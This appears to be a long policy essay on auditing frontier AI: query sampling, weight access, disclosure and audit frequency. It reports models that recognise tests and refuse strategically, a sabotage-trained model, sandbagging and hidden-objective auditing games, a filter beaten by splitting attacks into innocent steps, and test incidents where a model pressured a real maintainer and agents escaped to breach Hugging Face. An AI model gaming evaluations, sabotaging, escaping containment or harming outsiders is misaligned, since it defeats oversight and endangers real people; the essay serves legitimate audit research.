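Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model, mainly because other evidence may not describe the system people use. The same training data can produce models that differ greatly in accuracy and fairness, depending on how the company trains them. An auditor who finds hacking manuals in the example company's training data has reason to be suspicious, but hasn't shown that the chatbot will pass on their contents.

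Other evidence can still reveal a bad decision early. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists did not find until 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the formula or drop it.

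An auditor can use hypothesis testing to decide how much further access they need. They state the requirement, the error rate they will tolerate, and their assumptions about how the system produces the evidence. If the evidence cannot separate a compliant system from a non-compliant one at that error rate, the auditor needs to see more. A good sample of queries can settle a question about average refusal rates, but queries may not be enough to show that a company has made its model "forget" somebody's private data.

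The starting presumption also affects what a company wants to share. If the auditor presumes that the company complies, the company gains by withholding evidence. Cen and Alur see this incentive in New York City's hiring law, which doesn't say how much past data an employer must give the auditor. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company has to supply enough evidence to overturn the presumption. Presuming non-compliance seems better for frontier AI, where the company holds nearly all the evidence, although a safe company would fail the audit if no affordable test could confirm its claim.

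### What 3,000 refusals can prove

Suppose the example chatbot refuses all 3,000 of the auditor's independent requests for help with cyberattacks. The auditor can then give about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, as a 95 per cent upper bound on the true compliance rate, because if the rate were higher, the chatbot would refuse all 3,000 requests less than 5 per cent of the time. This is just enough to support the company's claim that the chatbot complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests.

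If the chatbot receives 10 million such requests a day, a failure rate at the 0.1 per cent bound would mean 10,000 harmful replies a day. To lower the bound to one harmful reply a day, the auditor would need to test about 30 million requests without a failure, equal to three days of real traffic.

The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran an automated auditor three times on each of 24 flawed models. The three runs always agreed on whether the flaw was there, so the researchers counted the 72 runs as 24 in their statistics. Similarly, 300 requests, each reworded ten times, may provide little more evidence than 300 tests, and the upper bound would then be about 1 per cent.

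A more serious limit is that the bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose 1 per cent of real requests split an attack into innocent-looking steps, the chatbot complies with half of them, and the auditor tests none of these requests. The auditor could send another million blunt requests and still record a perfect score, while the true compliance rate was at least 0.5 per cent, or 50,000 harmful replies a day.

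### Models that recognise tests

Even a perfectly chosen sample can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of testing. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model may learn to behave differently during tests without its developers intending it.

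Anthropic has published a transcript from an audit of a model that researchers had built to sabotage the company. Somebody asked the model to release another model without authorisation. Its reasoning before it answered included the question "Is this real or a test?" and the argument that, if the request was a trap, refusing might give it more freedom to commit sabotage later. The model then refused, so an auditor who saw only its answer would have recorded a pass.

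Suppose the example chatbot complies with 1 in 200 harmful requests in ordinary use, but recognises 90 per cent of the auditor's requests as tests and refuses all of those. The auditor will measure a compliance rate of about 1 in 2,000. The company will appear to meet its claim comfortably, although the rate in ordinary use is five times the limit it claimed.

This weakens one of Cen and Alur's arguments for black-box audits. They wrote in 2024 that the results were "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, whereas human recruiters can misreport their preferences during an audit. That guarantee no longer holds for models that can recognise an audit. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) goes further, arguing that for sufficiently capable models, an absence of observed failures is no longer strong evidence of robustness.

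As a remedy, the paper proposes that the auditor train a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations, to predict whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the probe consistently does better than chance, the model has information it could use to behave differently in tests. That would be a useful warning, but a model can have this information without acting on it.

### The argument for looking inside

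Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule out failures without extra assumptions. Testers have to guess which inputs matter and can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. A company that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

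Black-box access to a finished product also hides its parts, so an auditor of the example chatbot cannot learn how often the model would comply if the filter failed.

An auditor with the weights can design much stronger attacks. They can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use them to search directly for wording that makes the model comply. Some of these attacks look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. This shows how powerful gradients are, but also that an auditor without the weights can sometimes use another model's gradients instead.

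Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have almost entirely undone this training by fine-tuning models on a small number of harmful examples. By fine-tuning the example company's model in the same way, the auditor could find out what a thief would be able to do with the weights, which the chatbot's refusals wouldn't show.

Casper and colleagues also hope that auditors can rule out some failures by studying a model's activations. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users by echoing their politics. If no probe can predict from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot is probably not adjusting its answers in this way. But the probes may fail because the auditor built them poorly, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting large models are still imperfect.

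Their case is therefore stronger for finding failures than for proving that there are none.

### How much does deeper access help?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure the benefit of each. They trained probes to do three auditing tasks and varied how much of the model each probe could see, how many queries it received and how large it was.

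One task was to estimate the difference in a model's average predictions between two groups of people. More queries and larger probes helped a good deal, but access to the model's internals helped little, which makes sense because the answer depends only on the model's outputs.

Access mattered much more in a task where a dishonest company answered the auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries it used. Access to the model's activations helped, presumably because it is harder to fake a set of internal numbers that match the query.

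The remaining task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. The researchers scored the probes by how often they rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without activations scored 0.90 on average. Those trained on 100 transcripts with activations from the layer nearest the output scored 0.92. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor could therefore get most of the benefit from a small part of the model, which a company may be more willing to share.

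But when the researchers tested the best-equipped probes on kinds of lies they had not seen in training, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Auditors rarely know in advance what kind of lie they are looking for, so they should probably expect a score closer to the lower figure. The first two tasks also used small classifiers with five inputs, so those results may not apply well to frontier models.

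### The hidden-objective experiment

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a blind test of auditors that researchers at Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training, and to avoid revealing this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

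Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Goyal and colleagues note that teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that had only an API failed. The experiment has become a standard argument for giving auditors deep access.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team with the API. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of access to the weights from the effect of access to the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. An auditor who has to choose might do better to ask for a searchable copy of the data than for the weights.

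Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) later ran a harder game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They asked a team of auditors to pick out models that were sandbagging, meaning they hid their abilities during tests. An opposing team had trained some models to sandbag and given others odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors misjudged most of the models and did only somewhat better once they could train them.

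Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Probes gave some correct warnings, but also false alarms about harmless models. The most useful technique was training a model on a single correct answer from the test, which restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so the auditors could not treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. But if an auditor mainly wants to know how dangerous the example model could be, they can fine-tune it and measure what it can do, without settling whether it was sandbagging.

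### Automated auditors

Human experts are scarce, so researchers have built AI agents to do some of the auditing. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three. One of them, an investigator that could search training data and inspect activations, solved the hidden-objective game in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

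Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a human still had to review its output. The third wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and its tests worked in 88 per cent of runs. Anthropic used the hidden-objective game both to develop and to test the investigator, so the investigator's score may overstate its ability.

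Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of models, training 56 to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They gave a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, different tools for investigating them. It could make ten guesses about each model's behaviour, and passed if any was right. It passed in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, and the continuations sometimes revealed what the target had learned in training.

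Tools that read or altered activations did worse than this, and one was harmful. It altered activations to make the models more honest, but the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. On the models with the most resistant training, no tool was much better than ordinary chat.

These results are encouraging for auditors who cannot get the weights, but the best "black-box" tools still need access that a chatbot's users usually lack, such as the ability to remove the chat format or write the first words of its reply. An auditor should ask for this access early, because it is easy to provide and exposes no weights.

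Newer agents can do well on easier targets. Liu and Yang planted a flaw in 24 of 32 small models that predicted how stroke patients would fare, then gave all 32 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Using queries alone, it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and almost always listed it first. But of the problems it reported that the researchers could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of those were real but small, while 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. It also reported problems in nearly every run on the models with no planted flaw.

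The instructions listed the three kinds of flaw to look for, and the stroke models did not actively hide anything. A simple script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. The study therefore doesn't show how well such an agent would find an unexpected flaw in a frontier model. For now, it is sensible to use automated auditors to suggest problems that a person or a separate program then checks.

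### The case against deep access

The most obvious objection to giving auditors more access is that secrets could leak. Cen and Alur describe a company's training procedure as arguably its most valuable intellectual property, and the more an auditor sees, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system. An auditor who works for several AI companies could carry one company's methods to another, even unintentionally.

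Stolen weights would be worse still. If every organisation that holds a copy has a 1 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year, sending copies to three audit firms would raise the example company's yearly chance of at least one theft from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent.

Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study the weights without taking them off the company's servers. They add that employees may be the greater risk to trade secrets, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other. Both points are fair, though a company can dismiss an employee more easily than an auditor appointed by someone else. Restricting auditors to an API does not remove the risk to trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used API access to extract training data and train imitations of frontier models.

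Deep access also takes a lot of work to use. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning. An outside auditor who has the weights but not the company's code and advice could easily fine-tune the model badly and wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability.

The objection with the most new evidence is that white-box tools reveal less than their supporters hoped. They often did worse than clever prompting in Sheshadri and colleagues' study, and they gave false alarms in the sandbagging game. A company could reasonably ask why it should accept a security risk for such modest results.

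These findings weigh against demanding every kind of access in every audit, but they do little to justify limiting auditors to the public product. The example company's auditor needs to test the model without its filter to learn what happens if the filter fails, and to fine-tune the model to learn what someone who stole it could do with it. Neither test requires interpreting the model's activations.

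### A test that reached real people

Testing a model without its safeguards is itself risky, as AISI's accident in July 2026 showed. The institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

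AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. When researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So an auditor can't rely on a model's stated views to predict what it will do, or on a warning in the instructions to keep a test under control.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test, and the replay alone cannot show how much is real.

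OpenAI, like AISI, lost control of a test. Goyal and colleagues describe how its agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor who asks for a model without safeguards should first have to show that the test environment can contain it. Cutting the internet connection is the obvious precaution, but it makes the test less realistic and so perhaps easier for the model to recognise.

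### Giving access safely

Casper and colleagues describe a way to give auditors most of the benefits of white-box access without handing over the weights. The auditor writes a program, the company's servers run it on the model, and the auditor receives the results. The results need some limits, because certain combinations of the model's internal values would let the auditor reconstruct the weights. The company should be able to object to a request, but someone else should decide whether the objection is reasonable.

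An auditor could also develop tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to the company to run on the real model and data. This protects secrets well, but the auditor has to trust that the company ran the tests honestly on the right model.

Auditors can do the most sensitive work in a secure room at the company. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors similarly visit nuclear facilities in person. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team might see certain material on-site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. The auditor should be able to compare a random sample of these summaries with the originals, because a summary can omit something important.

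Auditors who work on-site may still be unable to investigate thoroughly. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

Companies can also grant access in stages. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes levels that build on each other. Its second level, which may suit releases that bring a large jump in ability, adds fine-tuning, control over how the model chooses its words, more technical information and a longer testing period. Short testing periods have been a particular weakness. As of January 2026, no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 working days, the minimum under the EU's code of practice.

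At the example company, the auditor could begin with 3,000 requests through ordinary accounts, then test the model without its filter in an isolated environment, and then fine-tune it on the company's servers. Meanwhile, the auditor would use logs and interviews to check who can copy the weights. Working in stages limits the risk, but the auditor should not need a worrying result at one stage to reach the next. Otherwise, an auditor testing a model that hides its abilities would never get past the first stage.

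### Is the audited model the deployed one?

The audit is wasted if the company gives the auditor a different model from the one its customers use. The auditor can compare the two models using cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes it. But the hash of the customers' model has to come from the servers that handle their requests, so the auditor needs to watch the calculation there or have some other reason to trust it.

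An easier check is to send the same requests to the audited copy and, through accounts that do not identify the auditor, to the public product. Borderline requests are more useful than blatantly harmful ones, which two very different models may both refuse every time. If the audited copy answers 200 of 400 borderline requests and the public product answers 240, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 comparisons, assuming the requests are independent.

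Such a gap would not prove fraud, because the company might have changed the filter or the instructions it adds to each conversation, and neither change would show up in a fingerprint of the weights. The auditor would need the configuration records for both copies to find out what changed, and might then have to repeat the tests on the version customers use.

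## What should be disclosed, and to whom

By the end of an audit, the example company's auditor may know which server holds an unprotected copy of the weights, which requests get past the filter and how the company trains its models. Very few people should learn all of that, but the bank needs to know more than that the company passed. How much the auditor sees and how much other people are told are separate decisions, so a company can give an auditor deep access without publishing more of its secrets.

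Suppose an auditor finds three things. The chatbot complied with 1 in 2,000 harmful requests, which is within the claimed limit. Splitting an attack into ten harmless-looking requests defeats the filter. One of the ten internal systems the auditor examined holds an unprotected copy of the weights.

### What each reader needs

| Reader | What they have to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Management | What to repair | Everything, including the server's name and the requests that beat the filter |
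| Board | Whether to delay a release or replace an executive | The full report, straight from the auditor, and a list of problems still unrepaired |
| Regulator | Whether the company broke the law | The full report, and the evidence behind any disputed finding |
| Customers, such as the bank | Whether to buy, and what protection to add | The conclusions, what the audit covered, and any weakness that affects their own use |
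| Public, including researchers | Whether to trust the company and the auditor, or to press for new rules | The conclusions and their limits, the auditor's ties, and enough about the method to challenge it |

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division. The board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while other employees and government bodies would get a lightly redacted one. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Without that statement, a company could summarise the example audit by mentioning only the chatbot's good score.

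The audit report should go straight to the board, like an internal auditor's report. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quoted Anthropic's safety policy, which had executives share any external feedback with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release. The directors could still object then, but they would hear the feedback from the executives who had just decided to go ahead.

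### How much to tell the public

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary report and a detailed report.

A bare statement may be worse than disclosing nothing, because the bank would learn only that an auditor spent three weeks at the company and might take that as a good sign, although two of the three findings were bad. The bank would learn about all three findings from a summary, but not whether the evidence for them was good. People can also disagree about what a summary should include. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss that a company wants to omit because nobody was harmed, even though it exposed an important weakness. They recommend detailed reports, at least quarterly.

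Whatever its length, a public report is hard to use unless it covers the following.

| Item | What the example report would state |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which version of the chatbot the auditor tested, on which dates, and for which risks |
| Access | An API, the model without its filter, and the access logs of ten systems, for three weeks |
| Method | How the auditor chose and scored the 3,000 requests |
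| Exclusions | The other 30 systems, and anything the company refused to show |
| Findings | All three, with the criteria, the uncertainty and the level of assurance |
| The company's response | What it will repair and by when, and why it rejects any recommendation |
| The auditor's ties | The $2 million fee, who chose the auditor, and what the company could change in the report |

The report should also state when it expires. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests listing the changes that would make the results obsolete, such as substantial further training.

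They also scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, which developers and outside bodies published between 2023 and 2025. The scale ran from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how the company or institute chose and paid them. Seventeen reports gave no information about selection and pay. The scores measure openness, so a poor evaluation with a frank report could score well, but a reader who doesn't know what access the evaluators had cannot tell how thorough their tests were.

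Descriptions of methods are often incomplete too. EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, a database of published AI test results, shows that 78 per cent of results omit at least one detail of the set-up needed to rerun the test. Even with a complete record, the bank couldn't tell whether a score is good enough. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for presenting such results, leaves out that judgement because it depends on the use and the jurisdiction, but an audit report has to include it.

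### Does publication change what companies do?

The argument for publishing everything is that it lets outsiders check the auditor's reasoning, lets other companies look for the same weaknesses, and gives the audited company a reason to fix them. The best-known evidence that publication creates this incentive comes from face analysis.

The 2018 study *Gender Shades* tested how often software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, got a person's gender wrong in photographs of members of parliament, and it named all three companies. Its researchers had sent them the results privately in December 2017, about seven weeks before The New York Times named the companies. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the tests and added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

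| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months. The error rate for darker-skinned women, the worst-served group in the follow-up, fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

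This is encouraging but early evidence. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The sample is only five companies, and nobody assigned them at random. The study also cannot separate the effect of being named from the effects of press coverage and the pressure of seeing competitors in the same table.

IBM's response shows why any published figure should come with the method behind it. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women after its update, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with a confidence score above 99 per cent.

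Later work suggests that companies may repair only what auditors publicise. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Microsoft and Amazon had already been through public audits of gender classification, and their gaps on that task were 0.25 and 0.5 points. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points. But on guessing age, which the earlier audits had not tested, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points, against 11 for Clarifai. This doesn't prove that the two companies ignored age, which may simply be harder to get right.

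Publishing a fault therefore seems able to get it repaired, but an auditor shouldn't expect the repair to cover similar faults. If the example auditor publishes the ten-step attack, the company may block ten-step attacks but remain open to twenty-step ones. The auditor should keep some test requests private and vary them next time.

### Objections to full publication

Most of what a reader needs is not a trade secret. Competitors gain little from learning the auditor's fee, the number of test requests or that 30 systems went unexamined. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, but think these reasons don't come close to explaining the gaps in current reports. Disclosure is harder when the evidence itself is secret, as when METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's research was accelerating. In such cases,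 the auditor can publish the conclusion, its uncertainty and the kind of evidence behind it, and a second auditor can check the rest in confidence.

Security is a better reason for withholding detail. Publishing the server's name before the company has secured it would help thieves, and publishing the ten requests would help criminals. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default, but allows what UK AISI summarises as "selective disclosure", such as withholding data on biological or cyber weapons and methods for defeating safeguards. Published test questions can also end up in a model's training data and spoil the next test. None of this justifies hiding that the weakness exists, at least once the company has had time to repair it.

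The hardest objection to assess is that people will tell the auditor less. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places the auditor can't see. Companies may also hesitate to hand over board minutes and incident reports, because a court could later force the auditor to disclose them. That risk exists even if the auditor publishes nothing, so secrecy only partly answers the objection.

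Publishing an audit's findings may make staff less candid but the company more likely to fix what the auditor finds, and whether it does more good than harm depends on the size of each effect. Suppose that in a confidential audit there is a 60 per cent chance that an engineer mentions the unprotected copy of the weights, and a 50 per cent chance that the company then secures it. The audit leads to a repair 30 per cent of the time. If publication cuts the chance that the engineer mentions the copy to 40 per cent but raises the chance that the company then secures it to 90 per cent, the audit leads to a repair 36 per cent of the time. If the engineer's chance of mentioning it falls to 30 per cent instead, repairs drop to 27 per cent and publication has done harm. Neither effect seems to have been measured at AI companies. An auditor can limit the loss of candour by publishing findings without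 quoting or identifying the staff whose information led to them.

### The case for confidential reports

In a confidential report, auditors can name specific servers, quote engineers and speculate about what else might be wrong. The report is also quicker to prepare because nobody has to check it for secrets, and a company may agree to an audit that it would refuse if the results were public. If the aim is only to help management repair the product, a confidential report may well be best.

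If only the company receives the report, it can bury a bad finding. The engineers might secure the server, since that is cheap, but ignore the filter because a better one would annoy paying customers. Nobody outside would know that an auditor had warned them. Sending the report to the board helps if the directors care more about the danger than the sales, and sending it to a regulator helps if the regulator has the power to act, but the bank would still lack the information it needs.

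A reasonable compromise is to keep the dangerous details confidential but always publish the conclusions, good or bad. An auditor who has read both the full and redacted versions can tell the public whether the missing parts matter. METR did something like this in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, commenting publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

### Veto, redaction, delay and correction

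Companies usually want some control over what an auditor publishes. The four common forms of control have legitimate uses, but some are more dangerous than others.

| The company's right | Legitimate use | Abuse | A rule to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To veto the report | Stopping a report that would put people in danger | Hiding any bad result | No veto over conclusions; failing that, the auditor may announce that the audit took place and that the company blocked the findings |
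| To redact | Removing the server's name | Removing the fact that the server was unprotected | A short list of permitted reasons, a visible mark at each cut, and an arbitrator for disputes |
| To delay | Time to repair the filter | Waiting until the new model has launched | A fixed deadline, running from the day the company receives the draft |
| To correct facts | Pointing out a misread log | Arguing about tone until the auditor softens the report | A short deadline, evidence for each correction, and the last word for the auditor |

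The veto is the worst of these, because companies can use it to block every unfavourable audit. Charnock and colleagues discuss a milder version, an exit clause that lets a company block the findings but not the announcement of the audit's purpose and dates. This could work, because if companies publish their good results, readers will soon learn to treat an audit without findings as a warning. But the signal is weak if companies also block favourable reports for other reasons, and a bank that has never heard of the audit won't notice that the findings are missing.

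Redaction is hard to police because outsiders can't tell honest cuts from dishonest ones. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed letting companies remove commercially sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This leaves a large loophole, since a finding that would drive customers away is commercially sensitive. A narrower rule would let companies remove only information that a competitor could use to build a better product.

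Audit reports should also show readers where material has been left out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI set a good precedent by letting METR publish its *Frontier Risk Report* without their approval. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the report leaves out some supporting context and doesn't mark each omission.

Delaying a report can do nearly as much damage as vetoing it when models change quickly. If a company releases a major model every 110 days and holds a report back for 120, the public will read about a model the company has already replaced. *Gender Shades* gave companies about seven weeks' notice, which seems a sensible starting point for an ordinary flaw. A flaw that takes longer to repair might justify withholding the technical details for longer, but the auditor could still publish the conclusion.

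The company's right to correct factual errors is the easiest to defend, since auditors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. Readers can then see where the two sides disagreed, and the company has less reason to dispute minor wording.

### What system cards reveal about outside evaluators

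Much of what the public knows about outside testing comes from the companies' own system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 frontier system cards and found that 68 per cent were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several companies' cards, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. These figures cover only what evaluators and funders have disclosed, so other financial ties may exist.

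Companies differ in how much they reveal about outside evaluations. As of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, system cards often mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon had shared further details of some evaluations. Google DeepMind often referred to outside testing but typically did not name the testers, and it was usually unclear whether they could discuss their work.

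The terms of testing agreements are harder to find than the testers' names. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI answered that results from testing before release were confidential or needed its approval before publication. It also had the final say over what went into its system cards, though it showed evaluators its summaries before publishing them. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes a "confidentiality and accuracy review" before assessors publish more detailed work. That sounds like a right to redact and correct, but the approval requirement in the survey response lets OpenAI block publication entirely. OpenAI has also published excerpts from its agreements with testers, which is more than most companies have done.

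A developer can include a bad result in a system card and still play it down. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic published this finding, but Simula's researchers concluded that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They saw similar problems in OpenAI's documentation, and thought Anthropic was more open than its competitors in some other respects.

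Evaluators can get round this problem by publishing their own reports. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, has done so for GPT-5.5. Its report follows AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators that calls for evaluators to disclose who did the work, what access they had and what limits the company placed on publication. Before relying on an outside test cited in a system card, the bank should look for a report like this and, if there isn't one, ask the evaluator whether the company could have blocked publication.

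## One-off, periodic and continuous audits

Suppose the example company's auditor tests the chatbot in March and the bank reads the report in September. By then the company may have changed the model, the filter or both. Somebody has to decide how soon to test again, and whether to do so on a fixed date or after a change to the system.

### Four rhythms

A single audit before release happens while the company can still fix or cancel the product. But the auditor examines a product the public hasn't used yet, and the findings may not apply to later versions.

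Periodic audits repeat the examination on a schedule, such as once a year. They are easy to plan, and readers can compare one year with the next. But a problem can begin and end between audits. The gap in Anthropic's classifier lasted eleven months, so it could have fallen entirely between two yearly audits.

An event-triggered audit starts when a specified event occurs, such as a major release or a serious incident. The auditor then looks at the company just after the risk may have changed. But if the company decides which releases count as major, it can avoid an audit by calling a release minor.

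In continuous auditing, the auditor keeps examining the company, usually with software that collects and checks evidence automatically. In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki trace the idea to a 1989 accounting paper. They quote a 1999 definition from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, under which independent auditors issue a series of reports at the same time as, or shortly after, the events they cover. They also reviewed the tools and frameworks that existed then and found few directly suitable for continuous auditing of AI.

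### How findings age

Suppose the example company changes something every week, and each change has a 2 per cent chance of invalidating the finding that the chatbot complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. The probability that the finding still holds after *n* weeks is 0.98ⁿ, which is 77 per cent after 13 weeks and 35 per cent after a year.

More frequent audits help, but each extra one helps less. If every audit detects when an earlier finding no longer holds, and the company fixes the fault at once, the finding will hold for about 32 weeks of the year with one annual audit, 45 with four quarterly audits and 49 with 13 audits four weeks apart.

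A broad conclusion goes out of date faster than a narrow one. If the auditor's verdict on the whole company depends on five separate findings, each with the same 2 per cent weekly risk of ceasing to hold, there is a 27 per cent chance that all five will still hold after 13 weeks.

The 2 per cent is invented, and the calculation makes several assumptions that real companies will break:

- *Every change is equally risky.* A new model is much more likely to invalidate a finding than a new button. If three of the year's 52 changes are major releases, each with a 50 per cent chance of invalidating the finding, its chance of lasting the year falls from 35 to about 5 per cent.
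- *Every company has the same risk.* Suppose half of all companies never make a change that matters, and the other half face a 4 per cent risk every week. The average starts at 2 per cent, but 56 per cent of findings last the year. An auditor who knows a company's record can therefore set a better schedule than one who uses the industry average.
- *Only the company's changes matter.* The finding can also fail while the company does nothing, for example if criminals discover a new way to word their requests.
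- *A broken finding stays broken.* The company may switch the filter off in May and back on in June. An auditor who visits in April and July will find nothing wrong, although customers spent a month without the protection.

### Monitoring is not auditing

The example company probably has a dashboard that shows how many requests the filter blocks each hour. This is continuous monitoring, and the company needs it to run the product safely. It becomes continuous auditing only if an auditor independently examines either the chatbot or the dashboard.

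*New Practice Advisory Offers Guidance on Implementing Continuous Assurance*, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), divides internal auditors' continuous assurance work into overseeing management's monitoring and doing their own continuous auditing. In *The Idea of Continuous Assurance*, Marks argues that constantly testing transactions is management's job and that internal auditors may support it but should not take it over. An auditor who runs the company's monitoring would later have to judge their own work.

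AI researchers do not always distinguish auditing from monitoring. Minkkinen and colleagues define continuous AI auditing as a nearly real-time electronic support system for auditors. As a sign of its potential, they cite the EU's proposal to require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor those systems after sale. But a provider that checks its own product is monitoring it rather than auditing it, regardless of how often it checks.

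If the bank accepts the company's dashboard as an audit, it loses the independent check, because the company chooses what to measure, what counts as a failure and whether to tell anyone. If the company's scoring program misses half of the harmful replies, the dashboard will omit them, and looking at it more often will not reveal the error. An auditor could find the error by sending 100 requests known to produce harmful replies and counting how many of those replies appear on the dashboard.

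Something similar has happened with SOC 2 reports, in which accountants examine how a service company, such as a cloud provider, protects its customers' data. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, software vendors now sell tools that connect to a client's systems and pull evidence into a real-time dashboard for the auditor, which saves the client from submitting dozens of screenshots. But some vendors also promise results within weeks or even hours and refer clients to accountancy firms, which puts pressure on auditors to check less. One auditor complained of reports that were identical except for the client's logo.

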